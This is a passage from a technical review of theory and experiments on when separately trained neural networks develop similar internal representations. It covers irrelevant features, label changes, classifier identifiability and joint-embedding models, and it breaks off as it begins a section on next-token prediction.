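The best prediction also depends on the kind of network. *How Neural Networks Learn the Support is an Implicit Regularization Effect* (Beneventano, Pinto and Poggio, 2024) gives the example of a label equal to the square of an input that is symmetric around zero. A linear network cannot use this input, because its average product with the label is zero, but a ReLU network can. If this input were a unique feature, it could disrupt the alignment between two ReLU networks but not between two linear ones.

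This condition concerns only what the networks should predict, not whether their hidden layers also carry features that the prediction does not use. In the theorem, the gradient penalty excludes such features because any unused activation makes the hidden vector longer, which increases the gradients of the next layer's weights without lowering the loss. Braun and colleagues show that the loss alone does not exclude them. In a general solution for a two-layer linear network, the first layer may pass on irrelevant input directions almost freely, as long as the second layer ignores them or cancels their effect. Solutions with the smallest weights drop these directions, and so do those that minimise the combined size of the hidden representations and the output weights.

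In the animal example with c = 0, the labels depend on neither coat nor habitat. If each network still represented its unique feature in the hidden layer as strongly as body length, both would make perfect predictions, but their CKA score would be 0.5 instead of 1. The label condition is therefore useful in practice only to the extent that training removes features the labels do not require.

### What training does to irrelevant inputs

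For linear networks, Beneventano and colleagues worked out how this removal happens. They consider inputs that are uncorrelated with both the label and the relevant inputs. In expectation, a step of gradient descent on the full dataset multiplies each first-layer weight on such an input by

1 − η · a · E[xⱼ²],

where η is the step size, E[xⱼ²] is the average square of the input and a measures how strongly the later layers use the neuron. The weight shrinks, but if the later layers stop using the neuron first, a becomes zero and the shrinking stops. The irrelevant input then remains in the hidden layer, where it has no effect on the output.

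SGD with small batches shrinks the weight further. This effect grows with the step size, falls with the batch size, and is strongest when the labels are noisy. After the loss stops falling, the noise keeps the weights moving among equally good solutions. Beneventano and colleagues proved that, in a restricted class of linear networks, this movement eventually removes the irrelevant inputs from the first layer. They also trained non-linear networks on a target that depended on only some of the inputs. The networks reached similar losses, but those trained with smaller batches had much less weight on the irrelevant inputs.

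ReLU networks have no such guarantee. A ReLU neuron responds to only some examples, and an input uncorrelated with the prediction error over the whole dataset may be correlated with it over those examples. The weight on an irrelevant input can then grow. Beneventano and colleagues prove that weight decay fixes this problem by removing irrelevant inputs from the first layer at an exponential rate.

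Weight decay spoils the alignment of linear networks whose inputs differ in form, but it helps to remove features that are found in only one dataset and are not needed to predict the labels. Whether it makes two networks' representations more similar overall may therefore depend on whether their datasets differ more in form or in content.

Inputs that never vary in training cause a related problem. The corner pixels of MNIST digits have the same value in every image, so without weight decay, training leaves the weights attached to them at their random starting values. Similarly, if a network were trained only on black-and-white photographs and then tested on colour ones, its hidden layer might respond to colour arbitrarily. Braun and colleagues' analysis compares solutions that fix the representation on the training data, and only those with the smallest weights rule out this arbitrary response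 to directions not observed in training.

Inputs irrelevant to the task can also disturb a representation after it has formed. *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (2025) analyses several simple networks that keep learning from a stream of data. These inputs cause random fluctuations in the weights, which can make the representation drift over long periods. The effect appeared both with SGD and with Hebbian learning, in which connections strengthen when neurons are active together.

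### Feature contamination

*Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest theoretical reason to doubt that real networks ignore irrelevant features. It studies a two-layer ReLU network that learns to tell two classes apart. Each input is a sum of core features, whose sign depends on the class, and background features, which are independent of it. The core features are enough to predict the label perfectly, and the directions of all the features in the input space are at right angles to one another. The background features are therefore irrelevant and easy to separate, which seems ideal for ignoring them.

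The network learns the background even though it does not help separate the classes. Suppose the classes are mammals and jellyfish, and the brightness of the background varies in the same way for both. Early in training, many neurons come to respond almost only to one class. If a neuron responds to mammals, each mammal photograph pushes its weights towards everything in that photograph, including the bright background. In a linear network, the jellyfish photographs would cancel the push towards the background. But a ReLU neuron that outputs zero for jellyfish is not updated by those photographs, so its weights keep moving towards the background.

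Zhang and colleagues prove that, even with limited weight decay, the total contribution of the background features in a constant fraction of the neurons grows to the same order of magnitude as that of the core features, up to logarithmic factors. With linear units instead of ReLUs, the weights on each background feature stay about as small as they were at random initialization. The linear model behind the alignment theorem therefore lacks the mechanism that makes the ReLU network learn background features.

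The proof assumes that the output weights stay fixed during training and that background features are never negative in the training data, so their average is well above zero. The one-sided push depends on this average and would be much weaker for features that are negative as often as positive. In simulations, however, contamination also occurred with other activation functions, with optimisers that adapt their step sizes, and with a non-linear relation between the core features and the label.

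The evidence for deep networks is less direct. Zhang and colleagues added red pixels, unrelated to the class, around the images of CIFAR-10 and trained a ResNet, a common type of image classifier, on the modified images. Pictures of its learned features differed clearly in colour from those of a ResNet trained on the original images. This indicates that the irrelevant red reached the deeper layers, but it doesn't show how much of the variance in those layers the red accounts for.

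If A's photographs vary in the brightness of a studio backdrop and B's in the amount of foliage, Zhang and colleagues' result implies that each network's neurons will respond partly to the background in its own photographs. The two networks' representations will then differ, even though both learned the same labels from the same separable core features. Zhang and colleagues did not compare such a pair of networks.

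In another experiment, they trained new networks to reproduce the representations of large pretrained image models on a given training set. The copies performed about as well as the originals on similar images. On shifted versions of ImageNet, however, the copies closed only about half of the robustness gap between ordinary networks and the originals, and even less on two of the other datasets. Two networks may thus be nearly aligned on the data they were trained on and much less so elsewhere.

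### How much irrelevant information trained networks retain

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) made images that each showed one of ten shapes in one of ten colours and one of ten textures. They trained two standard image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to name just one of these properties. In this experiment the three properties were uncorrelated. They then froze each network and trained a linear classifier, called a decoder, to read all three properties from the network's upper layers.

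A decoder could identify colour, shape and texture even in untrained networks. Colour was the easiest to decode, followed by shape and then texture, and the decoder identified colour perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer. Training made the property the labels required easier to decode, unless accuracy was already at the ceiling, and made the other two harder. But the decoder still identified those two at above the chance level of 14.3%, so training had suppressed them without removing them. The same pattern appeared with images of large letters made up of small ones, when the network had to name only the large letter or only the small one.

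More recently, *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) supports the same conclusion for networks designed to predict a label through concepts that people can name, such as the colour of a bird's wing. The paper notes that training does not reward networks for keeping information unrelated to their task, but they often keep it. Adding an explicit penalty on such information removed most of it and largely preserved the concepts.

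In *Hidden, not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) studied a small autoencoder, a network that compresses its inputs and then reconstructs them. When the loss left out a feature's own output, training on the other outputs could still weaken that feature's contribution. Flexible predictors could still detect the feature in the network, so a feature's absence from the output is poor evidence that it is gone from the representation.

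Hermann and Lampinen saw irrelevant features weaken during training, while Zhang and colleagues saw them grow, but they used different measures. In their work on feature contamination, Zhang and colleagues tracked how strongly single neurons respond to a background feature. Hermann and Lampinen used a decoder, which has to distinguish the feature from everything else in the layer. That may become harder when every neuron mixes the feature with the core features. Neither measure translates directly into alignment. For example, a decoder can recover a feature that accounts for a tiny share of the variance and so barely changes CKA.

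In *Signal-Noise Factorization Isolates Nuisance Variation into Removable Subspaces*, Kirti and Zylberberg (2026) trained ResNet-18 networks to recognise eight types of blood cell. They then distorted the test images in eleven ways, such as blurring, at five levels of severity. The distortions did not change the type of cell, but they did change the activations in the last hidden layer. In networks trained with ordinary weight decay, 11 directions accounted for more than 90% of this change.

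A penalty on irrelevant variation along the directions used to tell the classes apart kept more of the change separate from the class information. It did not eliminate the change, which now took 33 directions to reach the same share. Average accuracy on distorted images rose from 57.9% to 61.0%, and rose substantially further when Kirti and Zylberberg estimated the main directions of distortion and removed them from the representation. The distortions were new to the networks, so the experiment does not show what happens to irrelevant variation that is present throughout training. But it suggests a way to compare networks with different unique features. If each network keeps its irrelevant variation in directions separate from the class information, researchers could remove those directions before measuring how well the remaining representations agree.

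### Easy features and shortcuts

Networks can also fail to use shared features that the labels do require. In another of Hermann and Lampinen's experiments, two properties each predicted the label perfectly. For example, every triangle might be red and every trapezoid orange. Colour was much easier to decode from the trained networks than shape, and shape than texture, which was also the order in the untrained networks. Training sometimes made the property that was harder to decode even harder to decode than before.

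A network can rely more on an easy feature than on a hard one, even when the easy feature is less reliable. Hermann and Lampinen trained a small network on strings of 32 zeros and ones. A hard feature, which required a non-linear calculation, matched the label 90% of the time. An easy feature, which a single linear layer could extract, matched it between 50% and 100% of the time, depending on the experiment. When the easy feature matched the label 80% of the time, the network already relied on it more than on the hard one.

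Suppose that both datasets contain the hard feature, but only A's contains the easy one, which matches the label 80% of the time. B would have to learn the hard feature, but A might largely neglect it. In the extreme case, A would encode only the easy feature and B only the hard one. If the features' errors are independent, their correlation is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and the CKA score is 0.23. Yet the hard feature predicts the label better, so when the two disagree, the best guess is to follow the hard one. A feature found in only one dataset can therefore displace a shared feature that is a better predictor.

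When the labels require both features, networks learn both but represent one more strongly than the other. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to report an easy feature and a hard one through separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks reported both perfectly on new data. But the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one for only about 5%, according to *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025).

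This is partly because networks learn easy features first. Training on the hard feature beforehand narrowed the gap but did not close it. Features that were more common in the training data also took up more of the representation. Two datasets with the same features and labels could therefore produce different representations if a feature were common in one and rare in the other.

Hard features also lead to less consistent representations. For example, a network can compute whether exactly one of two inputs is on in several ways. It can check that at least one is on and that they are not both on, or it can check separately for each of the two cases in which only one is on. These methods give the same answer but produce different patterns of activation. In Hermann and Lampinen's image experiments, the correlation between two separately trained networks' lists of distances between inputs was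 0.41 for networks that named the texture and 0.62 for those that named the shape. The baseline for comparing networks trained on different datasets therefore depends on which features they learn.

The imbalance between easy and hard features can make the effect of a unique feature look much smaller or larger than it is. Suppose two networks each need and encode two features, one shared and one unique, and the easy feature has ten times the variance of the hard one. If the shared feature is the easy one, CKA is 1/(1 + 0.1²), or 0.99. If the shared feature is the hard one, CKA is 1/(1 + 10²), or 0.01.

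## When the two networks are trained on different labels

Labels determine which features a network has to encode and how strongly it encodes them. Two networks trained on identical inputs can therefore learn different representations, even if their labels carry the same information.

### A change of units in the labels

Ziyin and Chuang proved that two linear networks stay perfectly aligned under an invertible transformation of the inputs, and showed that this doesn't hold for the labels. Suppose the inputs are again an animal's body length and the brightness of its coat, independent and each with mean 0 and variance 1. The labels are the animal's running speed, which equals its length plus noise, and its warmth in the sun, which equals its brightness plus noise. The noise in each label has variance 1. Both networks receive the same inputs and speeds, but B's warmth values are in units half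 as large, which doubles both the values and their noise.

For network A, the matrix √Σ_ε V √Σ_x is the identity, and the representation that SGD's gradient penalty favours is (length, brightness), up to rotation and scale. For B, both V and √Σ_ε have 1 and 2 on the diagonal, so their product has 1 and 4. The representation uses the square roots of these numbers and is (length, 2 × brightness). The alignment is no longer perfect:

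CKA = (1 + 4) / (√2 × √17) = 0.86.

B could have made equally good predictions with the same hidden layer as A by doubling one output weight. But the error signal reaching the brightness neuron would then be four times as large as in A, because both the noise and the output weight would have doubled. The penalty is lowest when activations and error signals vary in the same proportions. B achieves this by doubling the activation and leaving the output weight at 1.

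Changing the units of the inputs has no such effect. If B's brightness values were ten times greater, V would be multiplied by 1/10 and √Σ_x by 10, and the two factors would cancel. A change in the labels multiplies V and √Σ_ε by the same factor, so the effects compound. The table separates the two effects and adds some more extreme changes.

| Change to B's warmth label | B's representation | CKA with A |
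|---|---|---|
| None | (length, brightness) | 1 |
| Dependence on brightness doubled, noise unchanged | (length, 1.4 × brightness) | 0.95 |
| Noise doubled, dependence unchanged | (length, 1.4 × brightness) | 0.95 |
| Whole label doubled | (length, 2 × brightness) | 0.86 |
| Whole label multiplied by ten | (length, 10 × brightness) | 0.71 |
| Label removed | (length) | 0.71 |

Doubling only the label noise does not change the best predictions. Two networks could therefore learn the same function from the same inputs and still have different representations because one set of annotators was less careful. Oddly, B encodes brightness more strongly when the warmth label is noisier.

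Reordering the labels, rotating them or multiplying them all by the same number does not make the representations less similar, because it changes neither the singular vectors in the input space nor the proportions of the singular values. Only stretching the labels more in some directions than in others reduces the similarity. Weight decay would make this reduction smaller, because the solution with the smallest weights is unaffected by the noise. That solution splits the factor of 2 evenly between the two layers, which gives a CKA of 0.95.

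Ziyin and Chuang ask whether some learning algorithm could produce representations that do not depend on transformations of the labels either. They note that suitable solutions exist, since the first layer need not depend on the labels at all. In the linear model, a simpler remedy is to rescale the labels before training so that their noise has the same variance in every direction. This would undo any invertible transformation of the labels, apart from a rotation. In practice, one would first have to train a network and estimate the noise from its errors.

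The prediction that label transformations break alignment "has not yet been empirically confirmed", according to Ziyin and Chuang, and there seems to be no published test since. Umar and Laio varied the noise in the labels, but both networks in each pair learned from the same source. It would be easy to test the prediction directly by repeating the MNIST experiment with transformed labels instead of transformed images, once with plain SGD and once with weight decay. The two versions should give different scores, so the test would also provide evidence about which mechanism is at work.

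### Errors that depend on the input

The theorem also assumes that the residual is independent of the input. Ziyin and Chuang mention in a footnote that alignment fails without this assumption. The reason is easiest to see in a network with two trainable layers and no fixed matrices. Before any simplification, the condition for the lowest penalty is

F · E[‖ε‖² xxᵀ] · Fᵀ = Kᵀ · E[‖Zx‖² εεᵀ] · K,

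where F and K are the maps before and after the hidden layer, as before, and E[·] is an average over the examples. If ε is independent of x, the average on the right splits into E[‖Zx‖²] times Σ_ε. The transformation Z then affects only an overall number. If ε depends on x, the factor ‖Zx‖² gives more weight to the errors on some examples than on others, and Z determines which ones.

Suppose both networks have the original labels, but the noise in each label is proportional to the matching input's distance from its average. Annotators might, for example, make their largest errors on unusual animals. If the inputs are Gaussian and B's brightness values are ten times as large as A's, B encodes brightness about 1.3 times as strongly as length, while A encodes both equally. CKA falls to 0.97, and a larger change of units would barely lower it further. Two networks of the same design with identical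 inputs would still align perfectly, but this kind of noise removes the guarantee that the form of the inputs makes no difference.

This loss is small in the example, but residuals usually depend on the input. For instance, a label might be 1 for a dog and 0 for any other animal. If the best possible prediction for a photograph is a probability p, the residual has variance p(1 − p). This is 0.25 for a blurred photograph that is equally likely to show a dog or a wolf, and about 0.01 for one that is 99% likely to show a dog. The same is true of language, because the next word is almost certain in some sentences and very uncertain in others. Classifiers and language models are also non-linear, so they need a different kind of theory.

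### When a classifier's outputs determine its representation

A model is identifiable if its outputs determine its representation up to some simple transformation. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved such a result for a large family of models that includes most classifiers and language models. These models give class y the probability

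p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′)),

where f(x) is the representation in the last hidden layer, g(y) is a vector of output weights for class y, and the sum runs over all classes y′.

The proof is short. Take the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two classes a and b. The sum cancels, which leaves

log p(a | x) − log p(b | x) = f(x) · (g(a) − g(b)).

If two networks give every class the same probability, the left side is the same for both. Each pair of classes therefore fixes the component of f(x) along one direction. If f(x) has M coordinates, M pairs with linearly independent differences determine it up to an invertible linear map.

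This requires at least M + 1 classes, and the differences between their weight vectors must span the whole space. Roeder and colleagues call this the diversity condition. With a last hidden layer of two neurons, the classes dog, cat and jellyfish can be enough. With only dog and cat, the outputs fix one direction, and the representation can vary freely at right angles to it. Real classifiers often don't meet the condition. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet has 2,048 neurons in its last hidden layer but only 1,000 classes, so the outputs can fix at most 999 directions. A vision transformer with 768 neurons in that layer can meet it, as can the language model GPT-2, whose classes are about 50,000 word pieces.

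This similarity is weaker than perfect alignment because the linear map need not be a rotation. For example, (length, brightness) and (length, 2 × brightness) are equivalent under it. The representations therefore remained equivalent when the warmth label changed units. Much of the apparent conflict between theories of labels is about whether stretching a representation counts as making it different.

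Roeder and colleagues measured similarity with canonical correlation, which finds the linear maps that make two representations correlate as strongly as possible. They trained two small networks, each with a last hidden layer of two neurons, to sort points in a plane into 18 classes, and the correlation between their representations rose close to its maximum. Among four published sizes of GPT-2, the last hidden layers were much more strongly correlated than the earlier layers, to which the theorem does not apply.

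The theorem can apply to two networks trained on different photographs, but they must assign the same probability to every class, not just have the same most likely class. Suppose two networks, A and B, each with a single neuron in the last hidden layer, learn to tell dogs from cats, but someone has swapped 10% of B's labels at random. For photographs that are dogs with probability 50%, 90%, 99% and 99.9%, A's neuron should respond in proportion to the log-odds, which are 0, 2.2, 4.6 and 6.9. For B, the log-odds are 0, 1.5, 2.1 and 2.2. The networks would classify every photograph the same way, but no linear map turns one set of responses into the other.

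### Recovering the variables behind the data

If the data have a suitable structure, the labels may not have to match. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, model each input as the product of a few latent variables, such as an object's size and position. They prove that a classifier's last hidden layer is a linear function of these variables under the following conditions:

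- The latent variables form a point on a sphere, and each class has its own centre there. The examples of a class scatter around its centre equally in all directions, with the same spread for every class.
- The centres are varied enough to span the space, which takes at least d + 1 classes for d dimensions.
- Different latent points always produce different inputs.
- The representation has d dimensions, and training reaches the lowest possible cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers.

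Under these conditions, the log-odds between two classes are a linear function of the latent variables. They are also a linear function of the representation, as in the proof by Roeder and colleagues, so the representation must be a linear function of the latent variables. If two networks satisfy the conditions for the same latent variables, their representations are therefore linearly related. One network could learn from photographs and the other from negatives, and they could sort the images into different classes. Reizinger and colleagues conclude that an "(almost) arbitrary" classification task is sufficient. Randomly assigned labels would not qualify, because the classes would all have the same centre.

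In simulations with five dimensions and 100 classes, a linear function of the representation explained 99.8% of the variance in the latent variables. This fell to 97.5% with ten classes, 82.1% with 20 dimensions, and 65.5% when the examples lay very close to their class centres. The theorem covers all of these cases, so the shortfall must come from limited training data or from stopping short of the optimum.

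The theorem also assumes that the class centres span the space, so every latent variable helps to distinguish some of the classes. This excludes features that are irrelevant to the labels, which are the most troublesome kind. An example is a studio backdrop that varies in the same way for every class.

### Nearly equal outputs with different representations

No two trained networks have exactly the same outputs. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that nearly equal outputs do not guarantee similar representations. They measured the difference between outputs with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average difference between two models' log-probabilities, weighted by the probabilities of one model. Classes to which that model assigns very low probability therefore contribute little.

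The construction starts with a network in which the representations of each class lie near that class's weight vector. A second network uses the same weight vectors but assigns them to different classes, and moves each cluster of representations along with its vector. The representations of dogs might then lie next to those of trucks instead of cats. If the weight vectors are long, both networks give the right class a probability close to 1 for every input. Lengthening the vectors further makes the networks' outputs more alike without moving the representations. In one series of such pairs, the KL divergence between the outputs fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the canonical correlation between the representations never rose above about 0.001.

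The proof by Roeder and colleagues relies on ratios between all the probabilities, including tiny ones. One network may give "truck" a probability of one in a million for a photograph of a dog, and another may give it one in a billion. This difference barely affects the KL divergence but greatly changes the log-odds that determine the representation. So if every training example has one certain label, two networks can both come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss without having similar representations. Nielsen and colleagues warn that identifiability results such as those of Reizinger and colleagues may therefore be insufficient in practice.

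They also trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10. In one network, the trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in another between the automobiles and the horses. The two networks had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18) and a canonical correlation of 0.55. This is weaker evidence than the theorem because the networks performed about equally well but didn't have nearly equal outputs (the KL divergence between them was about 1.1). The networks also had to fit ten classes into a last hidden layer of two neurons, far fewer than usual.

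Closeness under a stricter measure of the outputs does guarantee similar representations. Nielsen and colleagues define a distance that compares how the log-probabilities of likely and unlikely classes vary across inputs. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the representations, on a scale where 1 means unrelated, is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of neurons in the last hidden layer. With 768 neurons, the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.00065, and even their small CIFAR-10 networks were not that close. In experiments with simple artificial data, however, wider networks had closer outputs by this measure and more similar representations.

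All of these results concern the last hidden layer. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) extends linear similarity to the layers below it, for networks that solve a hard task with no unneeded neurons. It measures a task's difficulty at a given layer by the smallest number of neurons the layer can use to solve it. If two networks are linearly equivalent at two adjacent layers, and the task requires at least 80 of the 100 neurons in the lower one, then at least 80% of those neurons have an exact counterpart in the other network, up to rescaling. A hard task can thus constrain individual neurons. However, large networks usually have many more neurons than they need, and the theorem only compares networks that solve the same task.

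### Many varied tasks

Networks trained on different labels may still have to encode the same features if each has enough labels. Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024) prove a version of this claim in *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning*. Their network receives noisy observations of a point with D coordinates, scrambled by a fixed function that never maps two points to the same value. It has to determine which side of each of several straight boundaries the point lies on.

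The network's confidence on each task indicates how far the point is from that task's boundary. If the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres and the network assigns an 84% probability to an animal being longer than a metre, its best estimate of the length is about 110 centimetres. Distances from D boundaries that face in independent directions are enough to locate the point. The theorem therefore requires at least D tasks whose boundaries span the space, some noise in the observations, and a network that outputs the correct probability for every task. Such a network must encode the best estimate of the point, and with the usual output functions a linear decoder can recover it to a good approximation.

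Without noise, every answer would be a certain yes or no, and the distances would be lost. Vafidis and colleagues found that a recurrent network formed a map of the two coordinates when trained with noise, but not when trained without it. With noise, a linear decoder fitted on three quarters of the plane explained 96% of the variance in the remaining quarter. Noisier training improved recovery of the coordinates, but the networks made more errors on their tasks. Recovery was poor when there were fewer tasks than coordinates.

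Vafidis and colleagues suggest that task diversity is the key factor behind the convergence described by the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Their theorem only partly supports this. It shows that each network contains the same coordinates, but two networks could still have a low CKA score if they weight those coordinates differently or encode other things as well.

### What the labels have to provide

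All of these theories require the labels to depend on the features the networks are meant to share. In the linear model, the hidden layer contains only directions that affect the labels. A classifier's class vectors must span its representation, and the boundaries of Vafidis and colleagues' tasks must span the space of latent variables. None of the theorems guarantees a shared representation when the labels depend on a feature that only one dataset contains.

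A guarantee of similarity also requires some uncertainty in the labels. If the labels are exact, the gradient penalty is zero at every perfect solution, and the labels don't show how unlikely each wrong class is. A clean dataset with one certain label per photograph is therefore a poor basis for such a guarantee, even though it is ideal for accuracy. Perfect alignment in the linear model also requires the uncertainty to be independent of the input, which is impossible with real classification labels.

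However, two networks can learn similar representations even from different labels. Suppose two linear networks both receive length and brightness but share no labels, and each label is a random mixture of length and brightness, plus noise of equal variance. Neither Ziyin and Chuang nor Vafidis and colleagues consider this case, but the equations of the alignment theorem give an average CKA of 0.50 if each network has one label, 0.81 with two labels each and 0.97 with ten. With many random mixtures, both networks encode length and brightness about equally strongly. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) reports a similar tendency in transformers that learned several tasks about the same world.

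This depends on the labels covering the features evenly. If all of A's labels depended mainly on length and all of B's mainly on brightness, adding more labels of the same kind would not make the two representations more similar.

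## Training without labels: what the prediction targets have in common

Most large models learn by self-supervised training, so their targets come from the data themselves. A feature found in only one dataset can become part of the target. A network that fills in a hidden patch of a studio photograph has to predict coat colour, and one that continues a caption has to predict the writer's choice of words. The label condition implies that these two networks should not align perfectly, because each target depends on something the other dataset lacks. Some training methods avoid this problem by building the targets differently.

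### Positive pairs and joint embeddings

Directly predicting a missing part of the input works well for text because a network can assign a probability to every word in a finite dictionary. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) explains that this is much harder for images. A common alternative is to compare representations instead of pixels. The network receives a positive pair, meaning two related inputs such as two crops of one photograph, and training makes their representations more similar.

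If this were the only goal, a network could meet it by giving every input the same representation, which would be useless. Contrastive learning prevents this collapse by also pushing apart the representations of inputs that do not belong together. Other methods restrict how the representations are distributed.

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts the representation of one member of a pair from that of the other. In the simplest version, the prediction for x′ is just the representation of x, so training minimises the average of

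‖f(x) − f(x′)‖²

over all positive pairs, together with a term or constraint that prevents collapse. One such constraint is whitening. Every coordinate of the representation must have mean 0 and variance 1, and no two coordinates may be correlated.

In the supervised linear model, a network could encode a barely useful feature so weakly that it hardly changed the CKA score. Whitening gives all directions the same variance, so a direction that encodes a unique feature affects the score as much as any other.

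### When separately trained encoders agree

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) proves that networks trained on different kinds of data can learn the same representation. In the paper's model, the world has a finite number of states, such as which animal a scene contains. Each kind of data, or modality, turns every state into a different input. One encoder learns only from pairs of photographs and another only from pairs of captions, but any two states are paired equally often in both datasets. If a photograph of a dog is paired with a photograph of a cat 30% of the time, then a caption about a dog is also paired with a caption about a cat 30% of the time.

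The two encoders then agree up to a rotation, provided that the best solution is unique up to a rotation (Theorem 1). Since every state has its own photograph, an encoder of photographs amounts to a function from states to vectors, and so does an encoder of captions. The loss depends only on this function and on how often each pair of states occurs. The optimization problem is therefore the same for both encoders, and so are its solutions.

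Ziyin and Chuang's proof covered only invertible linear changes to the inputs, whereas this one covers any change that keeps different states distinguishable. It also doesn't need SGD to remove stretches, because whitening rules them out. But it assumes that the encoder can be any function and that training finds the best one.

Balestriero and LeCun also show when a whitened solution is unique. If a coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1, the average squared difference between its values for two partners is 2(1 − μ), where μ is the correlation between those values. The best k coordinates are therefore the k uncorrelated functions of the state with the highest correlations. They come from the eigenvectors of a matrix K that lists how often each pair of states occurs, adjusted for how common the states are. Leaving out the constant function, the correlations are the eigenvalues μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ …. The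 solution is unique up to rotation if the spectral gap, μₖ − μₖ₊₁, is greater than 0.

### A world of three animals

Suppose the world contains dogs, cats and jellyfish, all equally common, and each encoder has one neuron. A dog's partner is a dog 60% of the time, a cat 30% and a jellyfish 10%. A cat's partner is a cat 60% of the time, a dog 30% and a jellyfish 10%. A jellyfish's partner is a jellyfish 80% of the time, a dog 10% and a cat 10%.

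One possible representation separates mammals from jellyfish, with activations of 0.71 for dogs and cats and −1.41 for jellyfish. Only pairs of a mammal and a jellyfish add to its loss. They make up 2/15 of all pairs and have a squared difference of 4.5, so the loss is 0.6. Another possible representation separates dogs from cats, with activations of 1.22 for dogs, −1.22 for cats and 0 for jellyfish. Pairs of a dog and a cat make up 1/5 of all pairs and have a squared difference of 6, so they add 1.2 to the loss. Pairs of a mammal and a jellyfish have a squared difference of 1.5 and add another 0.2, for a total of 1.4. These losses correspond to eigenvalues of 0.7 and 0.3. Because the first representation has the lower loss, both encoders will separate mammals from jellyfish, and they can differ only in sign.

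Now suppose the caption pairs change slightly, so that a dog's partner is a jellyfish 15% of the time and a cat's partner is a jellyfish only 5% of the time, with fewer dog–dog and more cat–cat pairs to compensate. The caption encoder then places dogs closer to jellyfish than it places cats. The table shows how much this matters at three frequencies of dog–cat pairs, each the same in both modalities.

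| Chance that a dog's partner is a cat | Eigenvalues for the photographs | CKA with identical pairs | CKA with altered caption pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.7 and 0.3 | 1 | 0.96 |
| 15% | 0.7 and 0.6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 0.7 and 0.7 | anything from 0 to 1 | anything from 0 to 1 |

The same small mismatch does more damage when the gap is narrow. Without a gap, separating dogs from cats serves the training objective as well as separating mammals from jellyfish, so two encoders trained on identical pairs may learn representations that have nothing in common.

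Theorem 2 gives the general rule. After the best rotation, the root-mean-square distance between the two representations is at most

(2√2 / δ) · min(√k · ‖K₁ − K₂‖₂, ‖K₁ − K₂‖),

where K₁ and K₂ are the pair matrices of the two modalities, δ is the spectral gap of K₂, ‖·‖₂ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector, and ‖·‖ is the norm used for CKA. For the altered captions in the first row, the distance is 0.20 and the bound is 0.56. Balestriero and LeCun also computed the exact solutions for 300 randomly generated worlds with 8 to 39 states. The distance never exceeded 18% of the bound. As the theorem is proved, the main thing to learn from this check is that the bound is usually very loose.

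With two neurons instead of one, whitening alone would force the three animals into an equilateral triangle, whatever the pairs were. Agreement between whitened encoders is therefore informative only if there are many more states than neurons.

### Features that a pair shares by accident

So far each state has had only one photograph and one caption. In a more realistic version of the model, an input also depends on a nuisance, a feature specific to its modality that varies independently of the state. Viewpoint and lighting are nuisances for a photograph, and wording is a nuisance for a caption.

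Theorem 3 gives the cost of encoding a nuisance. Let ρ be the fraction of a representation that the state explains, which is 1 if the representation depends on the state alone and 0 if it does not depend on the state at all. For two whitened encoders with k coordinates, the average squared distance after the best rotation is at least

2k(1 − ρ),

where ρ belongs to whichever encoder has the lower value. To see why, take a coordinate that encodes only lighting. It is uncorrelated with everything in the captions, and two uncorrelated coordinates with variance 1 have an average squared difference of 2. If r of the k coordinates encode only nuisance, the distance is at least 2r, and CKA is at most 1 − r/k.

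Whether an encoder learns the nuisance depends on what the two members of a positive pair have in common. Balestriero and LeCun call views good when they are separate observations of the same or related states, such as two people's descriptions of one scene. Only the states connect the two observations, so under a gap condition the encoder learns a function of the state alone. Bad views are two corrupted versions of one observation, such as two crops of a photograph, which share the lighting as well as the state.

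Proposition 3 gives the exact condition under which this does harm. Let αₖ be the correlation that two corrupted versions preserve along the k-th best direction of the state, and let β₁ be the highest correlation they preserve along any direction of the nuisance. Assuming a spectral gap, the encoder uses at least one coordinate for nuisance if and only if β₁ is greater than αₖ.

For example, two crops of a photograph might preserve the difference between mammals and jellyfish with a correlation of 0.9, the lighting with 0.8, and the difference between dogs and cats with only 0.5. An encoder with two neurons learns the first two features. Its CKA score with any whitened caption encoder of the same size is then at most 0.5, even though the photographs show which animals are dogs. A third neuron would not help, because it would encode a combination of the first two features, which has a correlation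 of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Only a fourth neuron would separate dogs from cats.

Besides the training pairs, corruption can also connect states, because inputs from different scenes can become identical once corrupted. For example, masking enough words turns "a dog runs on the beach" and "a bus stops on the bridge" into the same string. Theorem 4 accounts for this by using how often positive pairs connect any two states in the actual data. Under a gap condition, the encoder stays close to the solution for this pattern of connections, and the error disappears if the pairs do not mix state and nuisance.

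Two datasets can therefore lead to different representations even if the training method is the same. Balestriero and LeCun trained text encoders on different texts about the same 50 million web images. An encoder trained on literal descriptions of the images had a mutual 10-nearest-neighbour score of 0.092 with an image model, while one trained on the text that websites had supplied scored 0.056.

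### Next-token prediction

Language models learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. If h is the representation of the text so far and w_v is the output vector of token v, the loss for the correct token y is

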